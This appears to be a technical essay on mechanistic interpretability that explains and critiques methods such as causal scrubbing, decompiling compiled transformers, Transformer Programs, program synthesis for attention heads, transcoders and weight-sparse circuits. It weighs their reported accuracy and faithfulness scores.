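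An easier test would also be possible, changing only the network's input. The copy after SEP could contain a mistake, such as 14 6 instead of 14 23. The published program looks for the token after 6 and outputs 9, while the rival program outputs the third token, which is 6. This input is outside the task, so the network's output may match neither program, but the test would compare the two directly.

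### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by changing everything that should not matter if the explanation is correct and checking whether the network's output stays the same.

In the copying program, the first head's output at position 4 matters only for indicating that the preceding token is 23. Replacing this output with the head's output from a different string where the token before position 4 is also 23, such as BOS 51 23 88 7 SEP, should therefore make no difference. The same goes for every other position, each with its own randomly chosen string that has the right token in the right place. Components that the program leaves out receive values from random strings without this restriction. The network then finishes its run with this mixture of values and should still output 6. The score is the share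 of the network's original performance that remains, averaged over many inputs and random choices.

If the head's output also contained the current token, and the network relied on it, scrubbing would scramble that information and performance would drop. An interchange between two similar strings could miss this, while scrubbing could miss an error that an interchange would find. Scrubbing would also give a perfect score to the vague explanation that the whole network, as a single unit, computes the next token of the copy. It would replace the entire run with another that has the same answer, so the output would never change. That explanation is true but doesn't describe the mechanism. The score measures only whether an explanation is right about what can vary, so a detailed program that scores slightly lower may be far more informative than a vague one with a perfect score.

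During pruning, the pipeline replaces removed connections with constants. This is also an intervention, and it shows that the remaining parts are enough to produce the answers, but it doesn't check what those parts contain. Scrubbing checks whether they contain anything else that matters, and an interchange checks whether the network uses their contents as the program describes.

### Networks with a known program

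The most direct way to test a decompiler is to apply it to networks whose programs are already known. Thurnherr and Riesen did this with networks compiled by Tracr. They trained their decompiler on about 533,000 random programs and tested it on another 1,000. The decompiler writes a program piece by piece. In one setting, they gave it the correct beginning of the program before each new piece. In the other, it had to continue from its own output.

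| Result | Given the correct beginning | Continuing its own output |
|---|---|---|
| program runs | 60% | 91% |
| same outputs as the original program | 41% | 73% |
| identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |

The paper's abstract reports that over 30 per cent of programs were identical to the original and over 70 per cent were equivalent, combining the best figure from each setting. When the decompiler worked alone, 47 per cent of its programs gave the right outputs but differed from the original. Some of the differences are harmless. In one case the decompiler confused the absolute value of a number with a function that turns negative numbers into 0, but the number could never be negative. Other programs may use a different method altogether, and comparing outputs can't separate them from the harmless cases.

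Thurnherr and Riesen also examined 10,000 of their random programs and found that about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5 per cent were exact duplicates. Programs with different code but the same behaviour are therefore common, at least among short random programs. Two different programs may also compile to identical weights. No decompiler could then recover which one was the original from the weights, and it would make no sense to call either answer wrong.

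Their decompiler is a large neural network that learned to recognise compiled weights, so its success rate doesn't apply to the D-RASP pipeline. But Tracr networks would be a good test for the pipeline too. They have no layer norm, so the condition whose failure most often stopped the pipeline would hold automatically. Any remaining errors would come from pruning, fitting or the library.

Compiled weights are unusually tidy, however, so a method could do well on them and still fail on trained networks. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is meant to address this problem by providing test networks with realistic weights and known mechanisms. These networks learn their weights by gradient descent, as ordinary networks do, but the training also makes them respond to interchange interventions as a known program would.

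In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva use the same technique to test whether mechanisms can be told apart when their outputs are the same. The networks have to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for this task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. For each program, they produced 100 networks with different weights and architectures. Each of the 600 networks was right at least 96 per cent of the time, so its answers gave little indication of which program it contained.

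Sun and Toneva's measure, congruity, compares two networks without decompiling either. They make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the variant's internal values are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other network. Closeness means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of values into the other. Congruity is 0 if the variant is always closer to its own original, and near 1 if it is closer only about half the time, as it should be when both networks use the same mechanism.

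Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The measure could distinguish networks by exact program and by broader type of method, even though they behaved almost identically.

The two copying checkpoints would be an obvious case to try next. The pruning record already lists connections that don't affect the answers, which are needed to produce the variants. Low congruity would support Huang and colleagues' view that the mechanism changed after step 3,300, while high congruity would suggest that the network's method stayed the same and only the two programs' descriptions of it differ.

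## How is the check made on other networks, up to language models?

Huang and colleagues start from normally trained networks, so they have to check every simplification afterwards. One alternative is to constrain the architecture before training so that the network can only learn computations that translate into code. For language models, researchers replace one kind of component at a time and measure how much the model's output changes.

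### Networks that can only learn programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) modified the transformer so that its final weights always correspond to a Python program. Every variable has its own part of the residual stream, and each head or MLP adds its output as a new variable instead of summing it with the others. A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table of 0s and 1s, with a single 1 in each row, pairs every query value with one key value, as in "if the current token is `a`, look for an `a`". Some heads attend to the nearest match, or to the first token if there is none, and others count matches. An MLP reads two variables, so if each has k possible values, a table with k² entries describes the MLP completely.

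Gradient descent can't choose between such options directly, so during training the network uses random mixtures of them, which get closer to single options as a temperature setting falls from 3.0 to 0.01. Afterwards the researchers keep only the most probable option for each choice and translate the resulting network into Python. The program performs the same operations as this final network on every input, so match accuracy is 100 per cent by construction and needs no test. Replacing the mixtures with single options can lower the network's task accuracy, but this happens before the translation. The weights of the last layer, which turn the variables into output scores, remain learned numbers.

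On seven algorithmic tasks with strings of up to 8 tokens (16 for brackets), five of the programs were right on more than 99 per cent of tokens. For brackets of two types, the program was right on 99.09 per cent of tokens, so it would get only about 86 per cent of 16-token strings entirely right if its errors were independent.

On longer inputs, with strings of up to 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16, the constrained programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind ordinary transformers in the worst case. Reversing a string is one of the hard tasks at this size, and three training runs reached only 23 to 24 per cent. The constrained network can express a correct program for this task with just two layers of one head each, but training did not find it. When the researchers set the attention layers and the MLP's choice of inputs to match that program and trained the rest, two runs reached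 99.9 per cent and the third 80.8.

The constraints seem to reduce performance little on some language tasks. In finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, the constrained network had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.1, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. On four text classification tasks, its scores ranged from 3.0 points below the ordinary transformer's to 0.7 above. However, three of these tasks are a weak test, because a model that ignores word order came within 1.2 points of the constrained network on them.

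An exact program can still be hard to read. The best sorting program has 635 lines after automatic clean-up. In a shorter one of about 300 lines, one head looks for a 1 if the current position is near the beginning and for a 4 if it is later. Finding either number makes that number more likely in the output. Friedman, Wettig and Chen describe the programs for more complex tasks as collections of readable features rather than single readable algorithms.

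### A more flexible successor

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to reduce the loss of accuracy. They changed the training so that it gradually moves from softmax to sparsemax, a similar function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. They also added position information to the counting heads and a second kind of attention to the others, based on graded scores instead of a table of 0s and 1s. A small network calculates a number g between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture:

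```
attention  =  g × (table-based attention)  +  (1 − g) × (score-based attention)
```

The table compares per-token accuracy. The middle column contains their own rerun of the earlier method.

| Task | Original report | Rerun | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| reverse a string | 99.79% | 99.74% | 99.99% |
| count each token | 100.0% | 99.94% | 99.95% |
| count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.40% | 66.78% | 91.81% |
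| sort | 99.83% | 99.98% | 99.86% |
| list tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 76.44% | 80.80% |
| brackets, one type | 99.30% | 99.69% | 99.93% |
| brackets, two types | 99.09% | 97.98% | 98.14% |

The largest improvement, from 66.78 to 91.81 per cent, is measured against a rerun that did much worse than the original. The adaptive version still scores below the 98.40 per cent that Friedman, Wettig and Chen reported. The two papers used different amounts of training data, which may explain part of the difference. The programs did become shorter. The one for classifying questions by type went from 5,520 lines to 827, while its accuracy fell only from 84.2 to 83.6 per cent.

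The mixture also weakens the guarantee of agreement. Lai-Dang and colleagues extract the tables much as before, but the code they print for comparison contains neither the graded scores nor g. If g is below 1 in the trained network, this code omits part of what the network computes. The design then no longer guarantees exact agreement, so someone would have to measure it. The paper's main results give accuracy and program length, neither of which shows whether the code agrees with the network.

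### Fitting formulas to a discrete network

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, in which every variable is a single number. By the end of training, each head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP combines two numbers into a new one. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

The translation into code involves some guesswork. For each head, the researchers test whether it looks back a fixed number of positions or picks the largest or smallest number within a window. They accept either hypothesis if it holds for a large fraction of positions. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a sample of inputs and outputs. They then drop variables with very small output weights. Any of these steps can make the program differ from the network.

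In one task, the network receives 0s and 1s and must say whether the last two differ. If x is the current bit and y the one before, multiplying out the published code gives

```
output  =  0.01  +  0.99 x  +  0.99 y  −  2.00 x y
```

The published coefficients are rounded, and the formula simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

With outputs rounded to whole numbers, the programs reached 1.00 accuracy on 20 of 24 integer tasks and nearly solved two others. On the remaining two, they scored 0.67 for dividing a binary number by three and 0.02 for simulating motion in a magnetic field. Unlike Transformer Programs, the method can handle tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average. Most inputs had a fixed length of 10. Zhang and colleagues note that combining information from many positions may require more layers as inputs grow.

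The paper presents each program's root mean squared error (RMSE) as a measure of how faithful the extraction is. But the RMSE seems to measure the program's error against the correct answers instead of the network's outputs. On division by three, the program's RMSE is 0.469 and the network's mean squared training error is 0.220, which is 0.469 squared. The two figures match in the same way for the magnetic field task.

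Errors of this kind still limit how far apart the program and the network can be, because the RMSE between them on the same inputs is at most the sum of their separate errors. For a running sum, both errors are around 0.0000001, so the program's outputs must be almost identical to the network's. For division by three, the RMSE between them could be anything from 0 to 0.94, and we can't tell from the published scores whether the program reproduces the network's mistakes.

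Zhang and colleagues also steered networks towards different programs for the same task. A network trained on a simulated spring normally learned the rule y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t). When they hid the two latest outputs, the network learned y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1) instead. Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so both give the same outputs once the starting values match. As with the copying programs, telling which rule a network uses requires looking inside it.

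### Python in place of attention heads

Pretrained language models were not built to be translated, so substitution tests on them cover only some of the components. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas had a language model write Python functions that imitate attention heads. They studied all 1,664 heads of four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. For each head, the procedure was:

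1. Record the head's attention on simple children's stories and summarise the strongest weights in a prompt.
2. Ask the language model for a function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights.
3. Show it the examples that the function fits best and worst, and ask for one revision.
4. Keep the version that does better on new sentences.

Generating the programs cost about $150 in total. Each takes only the text as input, not the model's internal values, though it may use standard language tools, for instance to find the grammatical head of a phrase.

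The measure of overlap is intersection over union. If A is the head's table of weights and B the program's, then

```
overlap  =  Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B)      summing over all pairs of positions
```

Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all the weight on the first. The overlap is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 54 per cent, although the two place 70 per cent of the weight identically. In general, if they place a fraction s of the weight identically, the overlap is s / (2 − s), so an overlap of 70 per cent means that about 82 per cent of the weight is the same.

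The paper's abstract gives a median overlap of up to 70 per cent. The main text reports averages of 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 for TinyLlama and 79 for Llama-3B, but an appendix gives 61 for GPT-2 and 67 for TinyLlama. BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, was much harder to imitate.

These figures use the best program in the whole library for each head, which was rarely the one written for that head. In TinyLlama, the program written for a head had an average overlap of 28 per cent, and a program written for some other head did better in 99.9 per cent of cases. Many of the best programs simply attend to the first token. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink and generally think a head uses it when the head has little to contribute.

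### Does the model still work with the programs?

High overlap on an attention sink could be easy to reach and unimportant, so Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with programs supplying the attention weights for some heads, starting with those that had the highest overlap. The value and output matrices, the MLPs and all the other heads kept their learned weights.

They measured the effect as a change in perplexity, which is calculated from the probability that a model gives to each correct next token:

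```
perplexity  =  exp( −average log probability of the correct token )
```

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The paper reports an average increase in perplexity "as low as" 16 per cent when a quarter of the heads are replaced, so this figure is a best case. If perplexity rose from 10 to 11.6, the geometric mean probability of the correct token would fall by about 14 per cent. The test stories come from the same collection that the researchers used to write the programs.

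Two controls help to interpret the increase. In the first, the researchers replaced each head with a program of the wrong type, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, so the choice of program matters. In the second, they set the head's output to zero, which raised perplexity less than the wrong program did.

The second control is harder to beat. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs did less damage than replacing them with zeros at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did not visibly differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. TinyLlama's result at 25 per cent therefore shows that these heads are dispensable, but it is not evidence that the programs explain them. Hayes and colleagues likewise conclude that the first heads in the ranking are mostly attention sinks.

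The same problem affects their tests on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Replacing 30 to 40 per cent of the heads with programs did not significantly reduce accuracy, and they conclude that their method captures the role of these heads almost completely. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each score also comes from only 200 questions, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points at an accuracy of 50 per cent. The better evidence for the programs is that they outperform deletion on perplexity, and on accuracy when more heads are replaced.

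### Transcoders in place of MLPs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made the opposite substitution, replacing a model's MLPs while keeping its attention. The substitute is a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output using a very large number of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, which makes them easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* had already applied transcoders to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders, with up to 30 million features, on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

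They then ran the 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. With the largest transcoder, it did on 50 per cent of the test prompts. This is match accuracy for a single token, measured only on prompts where the original model predicted the token correctly with a confidence below 80 per cent. The selection excludes easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. It also excludes every error of the original model, so the score does not show whether the replacement makes the same mistakes. The replacement would fail the standard that Huang and colleagues apply to their small networks.

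To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. They record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's, and add it back as an error term. They also fix the attention weights and layer-norm divisors at their values on that prompt. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly.

A local replacement model is exact only for the prompt that supplied its error terms and attention weights, whereas the long D-RASP program works on any input. Even a very poor transcoder would give exact agreement, but with larger error terms. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the local model and the original may still use different mechanisms, so they change the strength of a feature in the original and check whether other features and the output respond as the local model predicts. The responses generally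 matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for the word's first letter, to the output. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, a step that the method leaves unexplained but that a program would have to compute.

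A program also needs rules that hold for every prompt. The transcoder's weights could in principle provide such rules, because they are the same for all prompts. But they are often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt, because they include many connections between features that interfere with one another. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless used them to explain how a model adds small numbers.

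### Circuits in models with few weights

Training can also make a language model simpler without forcing it to be a program. Gao and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by keeping most of the weights at zero. They then pruned the models to find the smallest circuit for each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. The researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they wanted by allowing more connections.

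The circuit has to perform the task when the rest of the model is ablated, which shows that it is sufficient. Gao and colleagues also removed only the circuit, and performance became much worse, which shows that the model has no complete backup elsewhere. The D-RASP pipeline includes no such check.

The circuit's remaining weights are still learned numbers, and a reader has to work out what they do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights in these models can be explained. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison.

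A circuit from a sparse model describes that model, not the dense ones in general use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with an existing dense one. They added linear maps, called bridges, that convert the internal values of one model into those of the other. The training rewards good predictions when some layers come from the sparse model and the others from the dense one. This makes the two models' internal values interchangeable to some degree, but layers with interchangeable values can still compute their outputs differently.

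### What each test replaces

The scores of these methods are hard to compare because each substitution leaves a different part of the network in place.

| Work | What the substitute covers | What stays learned | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | the whole network | some matrices, MLPs and biases | match accuracy, at least 90% after pruning |
| Friedman, Wettig and Chen | the whole network | weights of the last layer | task accuracy (agreement is exact) |
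| Zhang and colleagues | the whole network | coefficients in the formulas | task accuracy and RMSE |
| Hayes and colleagues | attention weights of some heads | everything else | overlap and rise in perplexity |
| Ameisen and colleagues | all MLPs | attention and the transcoder | same top token on 50% of selected prompts |
| Gao and colleagues | nothing, but most of the model is removed | all remaining weights | circuit size at a given accuracy |

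A small drop in performance is weaker evidence that a program is faithful when most of the network is still running. If a program replaces one of a model's 672 attention heads, the other 671 and all the MLPs can still produce a good prediction. A fair test compares the drop with the one caused by deleting the same head. When a program replaces the whole network, nothing else can compensate for its errors.

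In the language-model tests, the Python programs replace attention weights and the transcoders replace MLPs. Replacing both at once would leave much less of the original model, but the errors would probably add up. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder errors can compound from layer to layer.

### Could a language model be decompiled?

Bakalova limits the claim for D-RASP to small models and simple tasks. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model is equivalent to a short program, though they expect that some of its parts, such as induction heads, are.

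Language models store a lot of knowledge, which is one reason to share the doubt. No general rule determines whether an athlete plays football or baseball, so a program that gave the same answers as the model would need an entry for every athlete whose sport the model has memorised, and similar entries for spelling, grammar and everything else that has to be memorised. Such a program could be well organised but not short. The tasks that Huang and colleagues chose need almost no stored knowledge.

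The exact translation would also be enormous. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and by the counting rule for unsplit MLPs its program would have about 1.7 × 10²⁶ lines. Decompiling part of the model might still be possible, since pruning begins with components, and Li and Janson have already found a small circuit in GPT-2 small that way. But with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, a selector that compares tokens with tokens would have a matrix with 2.5 billion entries, and nobody could read it unless a simple primitive could replace it.

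An induction head is a better candidate because one rule covers every token. The copying program from D-RASP uses this rule, and so does a program that Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained on sequences such as `a1b2b2a`, where the answer is the number that followed the first `a`. Their program has two heads and was right on every held-out example. In both cases, the network learned a task that induction solves by itself, but a head in a language model may do other things as well.

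Researchers could test a program for an induction head in GPT-2 by putting it in place of the head and leaving the rest of the model running, as Hayes and colleagues did. They would need to compare the result with the result of deleting the head, both on repeated sequences and on ordinary text. If the program worked only on repeated sequences, it would describe one use of the head and miss others. A program extracted from a GPT-2 retrained to work without layer norm would have to pass the same test in the original model.
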